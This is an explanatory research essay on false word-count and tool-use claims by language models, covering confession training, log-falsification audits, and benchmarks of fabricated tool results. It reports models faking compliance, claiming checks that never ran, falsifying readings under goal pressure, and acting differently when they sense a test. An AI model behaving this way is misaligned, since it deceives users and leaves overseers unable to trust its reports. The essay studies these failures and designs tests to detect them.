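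The confession might also have been based on the model's reasoning from when it wrote the letter, which included a remark that the counts might not be exact. That remark alone could have been enough for it to guess that the letter had failed. OpenAI found that confessions still worked when the model had answered without written reasoning, but this general finding doesn't show what the model relied on in the chef example.

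The model writes each label right after its sentence, but it writes the confession with the whole letter in view and can count the words then. An accurate confession may therefore show only that the model could have found the right number if it had counted earlier. Barak and colleagues point out that the confession can also draw on internal activity from the original answer that the model never put into words. They suggest comparing confessions about a model's own answers with confessions about another model's answers. If both were equally accurate, the model would probably be counting the finished text, without special access to what it had known while writing.

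A confession resembles the length test's recount with the target visible, except that training has rewarded the model for recounting honestly. The experiment didn't show that the model could count the words, so the results don't give a persistence rate. The answer "did not comply" shows only that the model could tell something was wrong. OpenAI could come closer to a persistence rate by asking the model to include a word count for each sentence in its confession. If the model reported 11, 19 and 20, this would show that it could count the words.

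### A misreport or a rewarded habit

The Decoder's *OpenAI tests „Confessions“ to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* reports that the model faked compliance instead of counting. OpenAI likewise describes the word counts as a way of tricking the grader. But if the model skipped the count, it wrote numbers it hadn't checked rather than numbers it knew were false.

Reinforcement learning could have produced such unchecked labels. Suppose a few early answers happened to include labels, and the judge accepted 70% of the wrong answers with labels and 50% of those without. Training would make labels more common even if the model never compared a label with its sentence. In time, the model could come to write "(12)" as part of the format, as it does a full stop.

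The labels in the chef example look worse than an innocent mistake because the model wrote in its reasoning that its counts might be wrong, then gave exact numbers without a caveat. But the published excerpt contains neither a count of 11 nor any mention of the judge, so it fits an unchecked claim better than a knowing misreport.

The confession also doesn't show whether the model intended to mislead the judge or only approximated. In it, the model admits that the sentences have the wrong lengths but describes this as a failed attempt. That description would be fair if the model had only approximated, but incomplete if it had intended to mislead. A score for whether the model admitted the violation is the same in both cases.

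A simple follow-up would have the trained model label a finished letter with the targets hidden. If it wrote 11, 19 and 20 with the targets hidden but 12, 18 and 12 with them visible, counting ability could not explain the difference. If it wrote 12 and 18 even without the targets, it would probably be repeating a learned format.

### Honesty or thoroughness

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who has also studied self-report training, thinks confession training may make models' reports more thorough rather than make the models more honest. The model confessed fairly well even before this training, and Wu says an analysis of its errors at that stage found no intentional omissions, so there may have been no concealment for the training to correct.

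Barak and colleagues later analysed a newer training run, using tests unlike the training tasks. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name an instruction it had broken by misbehaving, and less likely to say it was unsure whether it had misbehaved. The model may have become more honest, but it may also have checked more carefully or become more willing to give a definite verdict.

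Wu cited the sentence-count experiment in reply to Marks because its false labels had emerged from training and the confessions still improved. He anticipated the objection that the early confessions were not lies and the model was "not trying hard enough to figure out the truth". He argued that, for most purposes, trying harder to get the right answer is close to being more honest.

This difference matters for explaining a false length claim. A model that confirms a label without counting has made a second unchecked claim. If training then leads it to count before it confesses, its confessions will become more accurate, even though it never had a correct number to conceal. The early confessions would have understated its ability to count.

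The researchers did not repeat the task training without confession training, so they don't know how much the confession reward contributed. Wu expected confession accuracy to be significantly lower without it, and a co-author expected it to stay flat. Marks thought it might rise anyway, because in unpublished experiments on a coding task he had seen signs that models get better at recognizing reward hacking as they learn to do it. One more training run could test these predictions.

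Marks also suggested having the user ask for the confession in an ordinary follow-up question. In his group's experiments, training models to use a specially marked "honest only" block worked no better than training them to be honest in ordinary answers and adding the block afterwards. If a plain question produced the same admissions about word counts, the special report format would not be needed to get them.

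### What a missing confession means

OpenAI's model rarely failed to confess. Across the tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, it committed a violation and did not admit it in an average of 4.4% of all cases, including cases with no violation. In the hallucination tests, the figure was 2.9%, but the model hallucinated in only 42.1% of cases, so it failed to admit about 7% of its hallucinations.

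Barak and colleagues found that the model was more likely to fail to confess a violation when it was confused than when it misbehaved intentionally. OpenAI adds that almost all of these failures came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed. A missing confession might therefore suggest that the model miscounted.

The inference is weaker in the other direction. Suppose the model makes 100 false length claims, 50 from confusion and 50 intentionally, and confesses to 70% of the confused claims and 98% of the intentional ones. These rates are invented, but they follow the pattern Barak and colleagues describe.

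| Source of the false claim | Confesses | Doesn't confess |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion | 35 | 15 |
| Intentional misbehaviour | 49 | 1 |

Confusion accounts for 15 of the 16 claims without a confession, but also for 35 of the 84 (42%) that the model admits. An admission is therefore poor evidence that the original claim was intentional, because a model may miscount the first time and find its mistake when it looks again.

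"Confusion" is also a broader category than miscounting. It covers unclear instructions, and could include a model that copied the target and never revisited it. Sorting the errors into confused and intentional ones requires deciding what the model knew, which is what an investigator would hope to learn from the confession.

A model may also detect its error and still not report it. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times, rewarding only correct solutions. Across the runs, the model solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and reported between 26% and 90% of its failures. Small differences between training runs affected how often it reported failure much more than how well it solved the puzzles.

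Feng and colleagues also inserted text at the point where the model could begin its report. A paragraph break, which the model had learned to write before an admission, made admissions more frequent and consistent. Adding a message that a checker had found the answer wrong did not make them more consistent, but supplying the first few words of the report had a larger effect. So a model can have evidence of its failure and still not mention it. Feng and colleagues say that the lack of an admission doesn't show whether the model recognized its error. Their models received no reward for admitting failure, so admissions might vary much less with confession training.

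The format of a confession can also make a model more lenient. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) found that models rate an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation presents it as their own. In one test, models had to tell correct code from incorrect code. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, they scored 0.99 on code from another source and 0.89 on code they had just written. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

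Wu had asked whether models judge their own work more leniently in the conversation format that confessions use, and he took the results as a clear yes. If the bias extends to word counts, a model may approve a false label that it would reject in someone else's text. The experimenter can check by presenting the labelled letter in a new conversation. If the model finds the error there but not in its confession, the omission wasn't due to an inability to count.

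### A replication that asked for the labels

A personal project by abhishuoza repeated the sentence-count experiment with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The model had to write five sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. An even smaller Qwen model judged the answers, but a program counted the words and set the reward for the confessions, so a confession could not earn a reward by misleading a weak judge.

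OpenAI's labels had appeared during training, but Qwen3-8B didn't develop them, or any other trick, on its own. The blogger then tried a programming task, training the model on examples in which code passed the public tests by storing the expected answers. The model solved easy problems properly and didn't use the trick on hard ones. To make it do so, the blogger would have had to write the intention into the example reasoning, and a later confession might then only repeat those examples. The blogger returned to word counts, using a prompt that told the model to put each sentence's word count in parentheses.

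The model was tested on 64 new answers at each of five stages. The table shows the share of answers in which every sentence had the right length, and how often the model still used false labels.

| Training steps | All sentences the right length | False labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 95% |
| 25 | 8% | 88% |
| 50 | 3% | 87% |
| 75 | 7% | 90% |
| 100 | 10% | 81% |

The confessions became more honest over the 100 steps. There were so few answers per stage that the small rise in correct answers could easily be due to chance.

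The labels are harder to interpret as reward hacking because the prompt asked for them. The model used them falsely at a 95% rate before this training had rewarded it for anything. It had to give a number after every sentence, and the prompt supplied 12 and 18. This resembles the self-report experiment in LIFEBench, where a required word count also gave models a reason to repeat the target. The model could have produced these labels by stating counts it hadn't checked, without trying to mislead a judge.

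False labels also became less common during training, although the weak judge tended to accept them as correct. Confession training may have contributed to this decline. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that confession training changes the same weights (the network's learned numerical settings) that the model uses for its ordinary answers. The replication has no run without confession training to test whether it contributed.

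In another test, abhishuoza added instructions that pressured the model to appear compliant. Confessions stayed honest when the instructions mentioned a reviewer who liked confident answers, or warned that failed answers would count against the model's score. But when the instructions told the model always to claim full compliance, it admitted only about 3% of its failures at every stage of training. This instruction had not made the model worse at counting, so the false confessions are not evidence of miscounting.

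The most useful test for identifying miscounting used models without confession training. They were told to use their reasoning to number every word of their sentences before writing the confession. This removed most of the incorrect confessions across several model sizes, so most of the errors seem to have come from models that hadn't checked their sentences. Larger models more often counted without being told to.

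The blogger abhishuoza also raises another possible explanation, that an instruction to number the words may signal that the reviewer knows how to catch a false claim. The blogger thinks this is unlikely for such small models but possible for more capable ones. An experimenter could test this by telling some models that a program will check their confession, without asking them to number anything. If the warning alone made the confessions accurate, the models could already count well enough but had lacked a reason to count or to report the result.

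## Claimed checks that were never run, and measurements reported falsely

In OpenAI's experiment and its replication, nobody could see whether the model had counted a sentence before labelling it. If the model counts with a program, the system that runs the program can keep a log. Researchers can then use the log to distinguish two false claims that look the same to the user. A model may write "I ran a word count: 250 words" when no program ran, or it may run the program, receive 236 and report 250.

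Published tests of these two failures use other tools, such as web searches, calendars and temperature readings, but anyone designing the length test can learn from their designs and mistakes.

### Claims to have run code that never ran

In April 2025 Transluce, a research organization that studies how AI models behave, reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 described running code to get its answers, although it had no tool for running code. In 71 transcripts it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT. We can tell this is false without checking a log, because a language model has no laptop. The count doesn't show how often the model made the claim, but it does show that the claim wasn't a one-off.

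OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, said it had completed tasks when it hadn't, or made up past experiences.

*Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small test that compared models' claims of tool use with their actual tool calls. In 148 runs, five models answered questions such as what the weather was in Tokyo, sometimes with tools and sometimes without. The author searched the answers for phrases such as "I searched" and checked whether the model had called a tool. Qwen3 32B and Llama 4 Scout each made false claims of tool use in 16.7% of runs, and Llama 4 Maverick did in 7.1%. Llama 3.1 8B and Kimi K2 made none.

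These figures are too rough to rank the models. Each condition had 6 to 14 trials, so 16.7% means one answer in six or two in twelve. Even for two in twelve, the 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 48%. The author concludes that Qwen3 failed and the Llama models passed, although Llama 4 Scout's rate was the same as Qwen3's. Qwen3 did worse in a second experiment, where it sometimes searched the web despite explicit instructions not to. Neither experiment included a tool for running code.

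*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) used larger samples, with 50 or 200 runs for each of thirteen models. The models handled requests with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Gurram counted an answer as fabricated if the model received no tool output but still stated a result that only a tool could supply. The fabrication rate was 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. The true rates are probably higher, because this rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged.

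Invented results can also convince people. Three annotators judged some of the answers using a description of each task, without the correct values. In eight cases where no tool had run, most of the annotators accepted the answer because it described a plausible result. Similarly, a user who reads "250 words" under a summary sees a plausible count but has no correct value to compare it with.

### What the log settles

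If the complete log of a run contains no program, the model's claim "I ran a word count" is false. But the log doesn't show why the model made it, and the reason can be mundane.

The models Gurram tested were supposed to write a tool request and then wait for the result. In 462 of the commercial models' 469 runs without a tool call, the model wrote the request and, in the same response, a final answer containing the result it expected. The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, accepted that answer and ended the run before the tool could start.

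A different interface can change how often a model calls tools. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with Gurram's harness and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls.

In a length test, a model might likewise request a word count and immediately add "The program counted 250 words." The log would contain no count, so the claim would be false. But the model had tried to start one, and a harness that paused after the request would have given it the true number. The experimenter should make the harness wait for each result and should keep everything the model writes, because a log of completed calls leaves out requests that never ran.

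A reasoning trace can narrow down the cause of a false claim. In the forum test, the author asked Qwen3 for Apple's stock price without giving it any tools. In its reasoning, the model decided to use a stock-price tool and wrote, "Let me check if the tool is available. Yes, it is." It then gave a price of $193.67. The trace shows the model reasoning as if it had the tool, though the author takes this as a sign that some models lie about their actions. Mistakenly assuming it had the tool can't explain the price, because no tool returned one.

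A case from 2026 looks more deliberate. According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol describes how the model edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. OpenAI says the model knew it hadn't. When challenged, the model found that its script had assigned the known answer instead of computing it. A word-counting program that printed 250 without reading the text would be taking the same shortcut.

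A log that recorded only the names of programs and their outputs could make such a claim look true, so the experimenter has to save the code as well.

When a model claims to have checked something internally, there may be no log of the check. In the forum question *Have others observed models claiming verification or rechecking*, a user describes a model that got the mean of five numbers wrong, then said it had rechecked the answer and confirmed it. The user found the error only by asking for the steps. The model may never have rechecked, or it may have rechecked and repeated its mistake.

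### A correct reading and a false report

In the second failure, the model takes a measurement but reports it falsely. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a 2025 test for this, called the log falsification evaluation. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gave each model a measuring tool and a second tool for reporting the readings to an auditor. The model had a reason to report a false value, because the true one could lead regulators to shut down the organization it worked for.

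The model's standing instructions also gave it a goal, worded mildly in some runs ("Your goal is X") and more strongly in others (for example, "Your only goal is X; nothing else matters").

| Model | False value, no nudge | False value, with nudge | Stood by it during the audit, with nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 3% | 21% | 18% |
| GPT-5, helpful-only | 93% | 99% | 99% |

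The helpful-only version lacks the usual safety training. Its results suggest that GPT-5 can falsify a reading and that safety training largely prevents this.

The nudge raised GPT-5's rate from 3% to 21% without making the tool's output any harder to read, so misreading the output can't explain the increase. GPT-5's reasoning suggests another explanation, because with the nudge the model typically reasoned that the goal in its instructions overrode its default policy of honesty.

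Without the nudge, GPT-5 often constructed elaborate justifications. In one run where it had to report a refrigerator's temperature, it invented a "backup refrigerator" and made up a temperature for it. Apollo saw other similar justifications, even when the model recognized elsewhere in its reasoning that it was being deceptive.

Comparable evidence that a model knowingly misreported a length would be a tool result of 236, a reported length of 250, and reasoning in which the model explains why it changed the number.

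### How close the audit comes to a word count

Apollo's test closely resembles the version of the length test in which the model must run a program and the log is private. In both, the model gets a number from a tool and only has to report it to someone who relies on that report, so miscounting is a poor explanation for a false number.

The biggest difference is that Apollo's scenario gives the model a motive to hide the reading, since the truth could close the organization. A model asked for a 250-word summary has a target, but no serious consequence follows if it writes 236 words. GPT-5's rate of 21% therefore doesn't predict how often it would misreport a word count. Even the 3% comes from runs in which an honest report could have serious consequences.

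The timing also differs. In the length test, the model claims 250 words before it sees the tool result, while in Apollo's test the false reading is usually the model's first claim about the measurement. The later audit is closer to the length test because the model must then defend or correct something it has already reported. With the nudge, GPT-5 stood by the false value in about six of every seven cases.

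An experimenter could add a motive for misreporting to the length test. The model would read the same tool result, 236, in three versions: one without a target, one with a target of 250, and one with the same target and a warning that the client will reject any other length. If the model reported 250 only in the third version, the threat of rejection would be the likely cause. That finding would not explain false claims in ordinary requests, where nobody mentions rejection.

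Results for one kind of false claim don't predict results for the other, and the model that looks more honest on one test can look less honest on another. When OpenAI tested models on browsing tasks with broken tools, o3 gave deceptive answers in 61% of cases and GPT-5's reasoning version did so in 11%. In Apollo's test with the nudge, o3 falsified 1% of readings and GPT-5 falsified 21%.

Training may explain part of this. OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it couldn't complete a task, including tasks with broken tools. The browsing test closely resembles that training, but Apollo's scenario resembles it less, because there the tool works and the model has to report an unwelcome result.

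GPT-5 may also have behaved differently because it recognized that it was being tested. In 48% of runs across Apollo's evaluations, it reasoned about how the task would be graded, and in 14% it reasoned about whether the task was testing its alignment. Within most individual tests, Apollo found no significant link between such reasoning and deception, but couldn't rule out that GPT-5 behaves better when tested than in ordinary use. The same doubt applies to the length test, since asking how many words a saved text has sounds like an exam question.

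A brief search found no log falsification rates for models newer than GPT-5. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* summarizes its later evaluations only briefly. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, tested in November 2025, sometimes falsified data, pretended to have completed tasks or denied its earlier actions. GPT-5.4 Thinking, tested in March 2026, had low rates of covert deception, comparable to those of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. In July 2026, Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with, but that finding is too broad to show whether the model would misreport a reading.

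### False claims caused by a broken counter

Apollo's test gave the model a usable reading, whereas Sethi and colleagues studied what models report when a tool returns nothing usable. Their benchmark has 1,024 items from 16 fictional areas, such as banking, stock control and medical results. Each question asks for an exact value, such as an account balance, that the model can get only from a tool. The tool fails in one of eight ways, and calling it again returns the same result.

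The main analysis covers the 688 items with a request for something the tool was meant to provide. The table gives the share of dishonest answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash when it was instructed to base its answer on the tool's value. The middle column shows what a similar fault might look like in a word counter.

| What the tool returned | Equivalent fault in a word counter | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
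| A redacted value | A privacy filter replaces the count with "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value | The count arrives as "#Zx!!" | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable data | The count is for an earlier draft | 18.6% |
| Data without the required field | The result gives characters but not words | 14.0% |
| An empty result | The result is blank | 8.1% |
| A result cut off too early | The output stops just before the number | 3.5% |
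| A server error or timeout | The program reports that it failed | 0.0% |

The tool marked the call as successful in every row but the last, so the model had to infer that the result was useless.

Sethi and colleagues count an answer as dishonest if it invents a value, passes on an unusable one without a warning, or refuses and gives a false reason. The published percentages correspond to 97 dishonest answers, of which 96 presented something as the value and one gave a false excuse. Some of the 96 may have repeated "[REDACTED]" or "#Zx!!", which nobody would mistake for a word count. The 45.3% could therefore overstate how often a similar fault in a counter would lead to a believable false length.

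An unnoticed fault in the counter could badly distort the persistence rate. Suppose an experimenter forces a model to run a counting program 100 times. In 80 runs the counter works, and the model gives a false length in 2 of them. In the other 20 the counter returns an unusable result marked as a success, and in 9 of them the model reports the target of 250 instead. The persistence rate, which includes only the runs where the counter worked, is 2/80, or 2.5%. An experimenter who didn't notice the fault would calculate 11/100, or 11%, and 9 of those 11 apparent misreports would come from the broken counter.

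When a model runs a working counter on the wrong text, the error is harder to notice. Gurram studied this kind of error by changing one detail in a model's first tool request, for example replacing London with Manchester. The tool then returned a valid answer to the wrong question. In runs where the tools worked without errors, 71.0% of final answers were wrong, compared with 26.3% for the same tasks without the change. It was rare for a model to notice the problem and repeat the request correctly.

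If a word counter opens the wrong file and returns 250, a model that reports 250 has reported the tool's result accurately. Comparing the logged count with the reference count exposes the error.

### When an error message isn't enough

The 0.0% rate for visible errors comes from one model under one prompt, and o3's results suggest that other models may react differently. OpenAI switched tools off or made them return error codes in the training tasks that correspond to its broken-tools test. If the test used similar faults, many of o3's deceptive answers came after a visible failure. OpenAI later ran its deception tests on GPT-5.4 Thinking and extended them to cover behaviours it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking, including the use of a calculator tool to avoid citations.

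Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, tested how newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, responded to visible failures. In each of 100 tasks, the model saw a request and a tool call that had plainly failed, such as a crashed test run or a missing attachment. With no special instructions about failures, six models wrongly claimed success in 22.8% of their answers.

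Most of these errors came from particular kinds of prompt. For the three models tested first, the false-success rate was near zero when the prompt was neutral, conveyed urgency or suggested an expected answer, but 85.0% when it forced the model to choose an answer. Many of the remaining errors came from prompts that pushed the model to conceal the failure. Each kind of prompt was used with different tasks, so the wording may not account for the whole difference.

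A forced choice, like LIFEBench's fixed format, does not allow "I don't know" as an answer. If a length test requires a number after the counter has failed, a model that replies "250" may only be filling in a required field.

Changing the format of the report helped in both studies. Sethi and colleagues told the model to state whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before it answered, which reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%. Zhu and colleagues compared a general instruction not to claim anything unobserved with a fixed report format with fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action.

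| Model | False success, no special instruction | With the general instruction | With the fixed report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |

Zhu and colleagues included no working tools, so their results don't show whether the fixed report would also make models doubt a correct result.

In a length test, such a report should be tested in a separate condition, because it may prevent the false claims under study. It could also show where the model says it got its number. If the evidence field contains "program output: 236" and the answer gives 250, the report shows the contradiction. If the evidence field contains "program output: 250" but the program returned 236, the model has misreported the tool result as well as the length.

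The wording of the counter's output also matters. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) found that agents made far fewer unsupported claims when the tool output stated clearly what it covered, whether it was complete and how uncertain it was. Clearer information about where the output came from made little difference. Models that checked the agents' answers also reversed their verdicts on the same false answers when they saw the clearer wording.

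An output of "236" doesn't show which text the program counted or how. The slightly longer "236 words in the complete summary, split at spaces" identifies the text and the counting rule, both for the model and for anyone checking its answer.

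## What can explain a false count once miscounting is unlikely

Suppose a model runs a word-counting program on its finished summary and reads the result, "236 words". It then tells the user, "This summary is exactly 250 words."

If the log shows that the result was usable, the model may have repeated a stock phrase from the request, failed to use the result, or made a mistake when comparing the correct count with the limit. It may also have followed a habit that training rewarded, or knowingly misreported the length.

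### A phrase from the request

When a user asks for "a 250-word summary" and the model replies, "Here is your 250-word summary," the number may be part of a name. Timber merchants similarly sell a "two-by-four" that measures about one and a half inches by three and a half. A model could get a count of 236 and still call the text a "250-word summary" because the user called it that.

This explanation fits the wording "your 250-word summary" well. It fits "exactly 250 words" less well, because "exactly" implies a measurement, and it hardly fits "The program counted 250 words", which is a claim about the tool's result.

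### A result the model doesn't use

Models sometimes call a tool, receive a good answer and leave it out of their reply. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured how often this happens on 750 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In each task, a simulated tool returned a value that differed from the one the model had probably memorized. A set of fixed rules and two language-model judges voted on whether the model had skipped the tool, ignored its result, added invented details or used the result properly.

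Soni's published rates use all 750 tasks as the denominator, including those in which the model never called the tool. The last column uses only the tasks with a tool call, so that it can be compared with the persistence rate.

| Model | Result ignored, share of all tasks | Result ignored, share of tasks with a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.67% | 0.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.74% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.41% | 5.2% |
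| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.48% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.17% | 14.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.43% | 38.3% |

Across all 19 models in the main comparison, the median in the last column is 3.7%, so the 2% error rate in the earlier Bayesian example may be too low for many models. But the tasks differ from a word count. An answer that omitted the tool's value could also count as ignoring it, and Soni chose values that conflicted with what models had probably learned. A model has no memorized length for a summary it has just written, but the target length could similarly compete with the tool result as a plausible number.

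Llama-3.1-8B also called a tool in 98% of 250 further tasks that didn't need one. It seems to call tools whether or not a task needs them, so a log entry showing that it ran a word count would be poor evidence that it used the count.

A model can also go wrong at different points after it receives the result. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) classifies agents' errors and separates misinterpreting a tool's output from failing to verify the final answer. If the program returns "14 lines, 236 words" and the model reports 14 words, it has misinterpreted the output. If it understands the output but leaves "250 words" in a closing line it drafted earlier, it has failed to verify its answer. Clearer output would help with the first error, but catching the second requires checking the final text.

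### The right count and the wrong verdict

A model can have the right number and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In a comment on Kaj_Sotala's LessWrong post *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a commenter describes giving Claude Opus 4 chat logs between a coach and a client and asking whether the coach had kept to a maximum of 10 sentences per message. Claude repeatedly answered that the coach had broken the limit, and listed messages of two to seven sentences as evidence.

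In one of these assessments, Claude listed replies of three and four sentences as going "significantly over", then added that the coach had never come close to the maximum. It also called the short replies appropriate. The same answer contained both the wrong verdict and the correct comparison, so Claude probably could tell that four is less than ten.

Giving the verdict first may have contributed to the false counts. In both assessments that the commenter quoted, Claude gave its verdict before the sentence counts, so it may have committed itself to claiming a violation and then presented whatever numbers it found as support. A few examples can't establish this, but an experimenter could test it by requiring the counts first.

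Claude had no obvious reason to misreport. It was assessing someone else's messages, and its error made them look less compliant than they were. A similar error about the summary might combine a correct count with a false verdict, as in "The program counted 236 words, so this meets your requirement of exactly 250."

A wrong comparison doesn't by itself explain a reported length of 250, but it could lead to one if the model first classified the summary as compliant and then wrote a length to match.

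### A rewarded habit or a knowing misreport

Training can also make a false statement habitual. Smith and colleagues distinguish conditioned deception, a learned or instinctive response to a cue, from tactical deception, which depends on how the deceiver expects to affect someone else's mind. An opossum that plays dead when threatened is responding to a cue, while a poker player who bluffs expects the opponent to draw a certain conclusion and would play differently if that expectation changed.

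One of Smith and colleagues' machine-learning examples is a model trained to summarize loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. It might have planned this to get past the monitor, or it might have acquired a reflex to write more harshly about some applicants. The researchers expect it was a reflex, because the training task was so narrow, but they say only further investigation could settle the question.

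A length claim could develop in the same way, as the false labels in OpenAI's confession experiment may have. A stock phrase and a rewarded habit can look identical in a single answer, but their origins differ, since a model could pick up the stock phrase from ordinary human writing without being rewarded for it.

The clearest evidence of a knowing misreport would be reasoning that explains the change from 236 to 250, like GPT-5's reasoning about its readings in Apollo's test. The absence of such reasoning is weaker evidence that the model didn't knowingly misreport. Smith and colleagues note that current models have trouble carrying out complicated deception without writing out a plan. But replacing 236 with 250 doesn't require a plan, so a model might do it without leaving a sign in the trace.

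### When a false statement counts as dishonest

Researchers use different standards here, and the 236-word summary shows where they disagree.

Ren and colleagues call a statement a lie only if it contradicts what the model believes and the model makes it to get the receiver to accept it as true. They infer the belief from consistent answers to neutral questions. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions about related details.

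This standard separates ignorance from dishonesty. In the tests, models trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). A benchmark that scored only whether the statements were true could have missed that difference. The result also suggests that models may keep misreporting lengths even as they get better at counting.

Under this standard, "exactly 250 words" contradicts the model's belief if the model answers 236 whenever someone asks neutrally. Intent is harder to establish. Ren and colleagues built it into their scenarios, such as writing a false press statement, rather than checking for it in each case. An ordinary request for a summary includes no plan to mislead. The experimenter could argue that the model meant the user to accept 250 if the user sees only that claim, but this is harder to argue if the program's output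 of 236 appears right above it.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, drop the requirement of intent. They define a knowing falsehood as an assertion that the model believes to be false, and accept any of three kinds of evidence for the belief:

- The context contains clear evidence of the fact, such as a tool result.
- The model states the fact when the experimenter removes a pressure to deny it.
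- The model could not have done well in training without learning the fact.

Under the first criterion, anyone with the transcript can classify the statement without questioning the model further, because the tool returned 236 and the model wrote 250. A clear count in the reasoning trace would also be enough, since the definition treats reasoning as part of the context.

This standard's main strength is that it is easy to apply, but it assumes that the model took in what it read. ToolFailBench shows that this assumption sometimes fails. If Llama-3.1-8B overlooked the tool result and wrote 250, the claim would still be a knowing falsehood under the first criterion. The definition also allows a knowing falsehood to be true. If the program opened the wrong file and returned 236 for a summary that had 250 words, a model that believed the program but reported 250 would meet the definition even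 though its claim was correct.

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses a similar definition, in which a lie is a statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. One test used multiple-choice questions selected because Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered them correctly when they were asked neutrally, but incorrectly when the prompt implied that the user meant to cause harm. The correct answers to the neutral versions show that the model had the knowledge.

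Under this definition, a statement would count as a lie even if the model was confused at that moment, provided it would recognize the falsehood in most other contexts. A model that answers 236 whenever the target is absent could therefore be lying when it writes "exactly 250 words", even if the sentence is only a stock phrase. This makes the definition useful for finding statements that contradict a model's knowledge, but it also covers behaviour that few people would call lying in a person.

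The strongest reason for caution comes from Smith and colleagues, who argue that developers can condition or "hard code" a model to output falsehoods that have little to do with its beliefs. Training may even change which answer the model treats as right when a certain cue appears. For instance, after a request for a specific length, a model might treat "How long is this?" as asking what length the user requested.

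Their test is that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps to predict what it does. A tool result of 236 in the context is some evidence that the model believes the count is 236, but its other behaviour should also fit that belief. If asked how many words to add to reach 300, for example, it should answer 64. An answer of 50 would mean that it was working from a count of 250.

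This demanding standard suits an accusation of deliberate deception, though it could leave many cases undecided. For the length test, it makes sense to select suspicious cases with the tool-result criterion, then question the model further before calling any of them a knowing misreport.

### Tests that separate the explanations

Each follow-up starts from the same saved summary and the same tool result of 236. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone applies. These predictions come from reasoning, not experiments.

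| Explanation | Count requested, target hidden | Number and verdict requested separately | Request changed to "at most 250" | Request changed to "exactly 2,000" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase | 236 | 236; doesn't comply | 250 | 2,000 |
| Result not used | A wrong number | A wrong number, with a verdict to match | A wrong number, perhaps 250 | A wrong number, perhaps 2,000 |
| Wrong comparison | 236 | 236; complies | 236, perhaps with a wrong verdict | 236, perhaps with a wrong verdict |
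| Rewarded habit | 236 | 250 if the habit extends to direct questions, otherwise 236 | 250 | 2,000 |
| Knowing misreport to appear compliant | 236 | 250; complies | 236 | 236, or a false number that is easier to believe |

**Hiding the target** shows whether the model can use the tool result at all. If the model still gives a wrong number, it is probably misreading or overlooking the result. A correct answer rules out a general inability to use the result, but any of the other four explanations could still be true.

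The experimenter can detect a wrong comparison by first asking for the number of words, then asking in a separate message whether that number meets the request. If the model answers "236" and then "yes, it meets the exact target" when the target was a different number, the error is in the comparison. Reversing the order of the questions in half the runs would show whether giving the verdict first changes the number the model reports.

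**Moving the target**, as is done for the two-target anchoring index, shows whether the false number follows the request. A model that overlooks the result and falls back on the target each time could also produce this pattern, so the test with the target hidden is important.

An absurd target length also helps distinguish repeated phrases from deception. A model that repeats phrases will call a 236-word text "your 2,000-word summary", but a model trying to make a user believe it has complied has reason to avoid an obviously false claim. The test isn't perfect, because a careless deceiver might still make the claim.

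Changing "exactly 250" to "at most 250" makes the 236-word summary compliant, so a model that misreports only to look compliant has no reason to say 250. If it still says 250, a phrase or habit is a more likely explanation.

**Quoting the tool result first** tests whether the model overlooked it. The experimenter tells the model to copy the program's output into a separate field before answering. If the model had been overlooking the result, most of the false claims should disappear. If it copies 236 correctly and then says that the summary has 250 words, it did not simply overlook the result.

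The quotation should go into a field the user won't see, and the instructions should make this clear to the model, because it may be less likely to make a false claim if the user can see the number.

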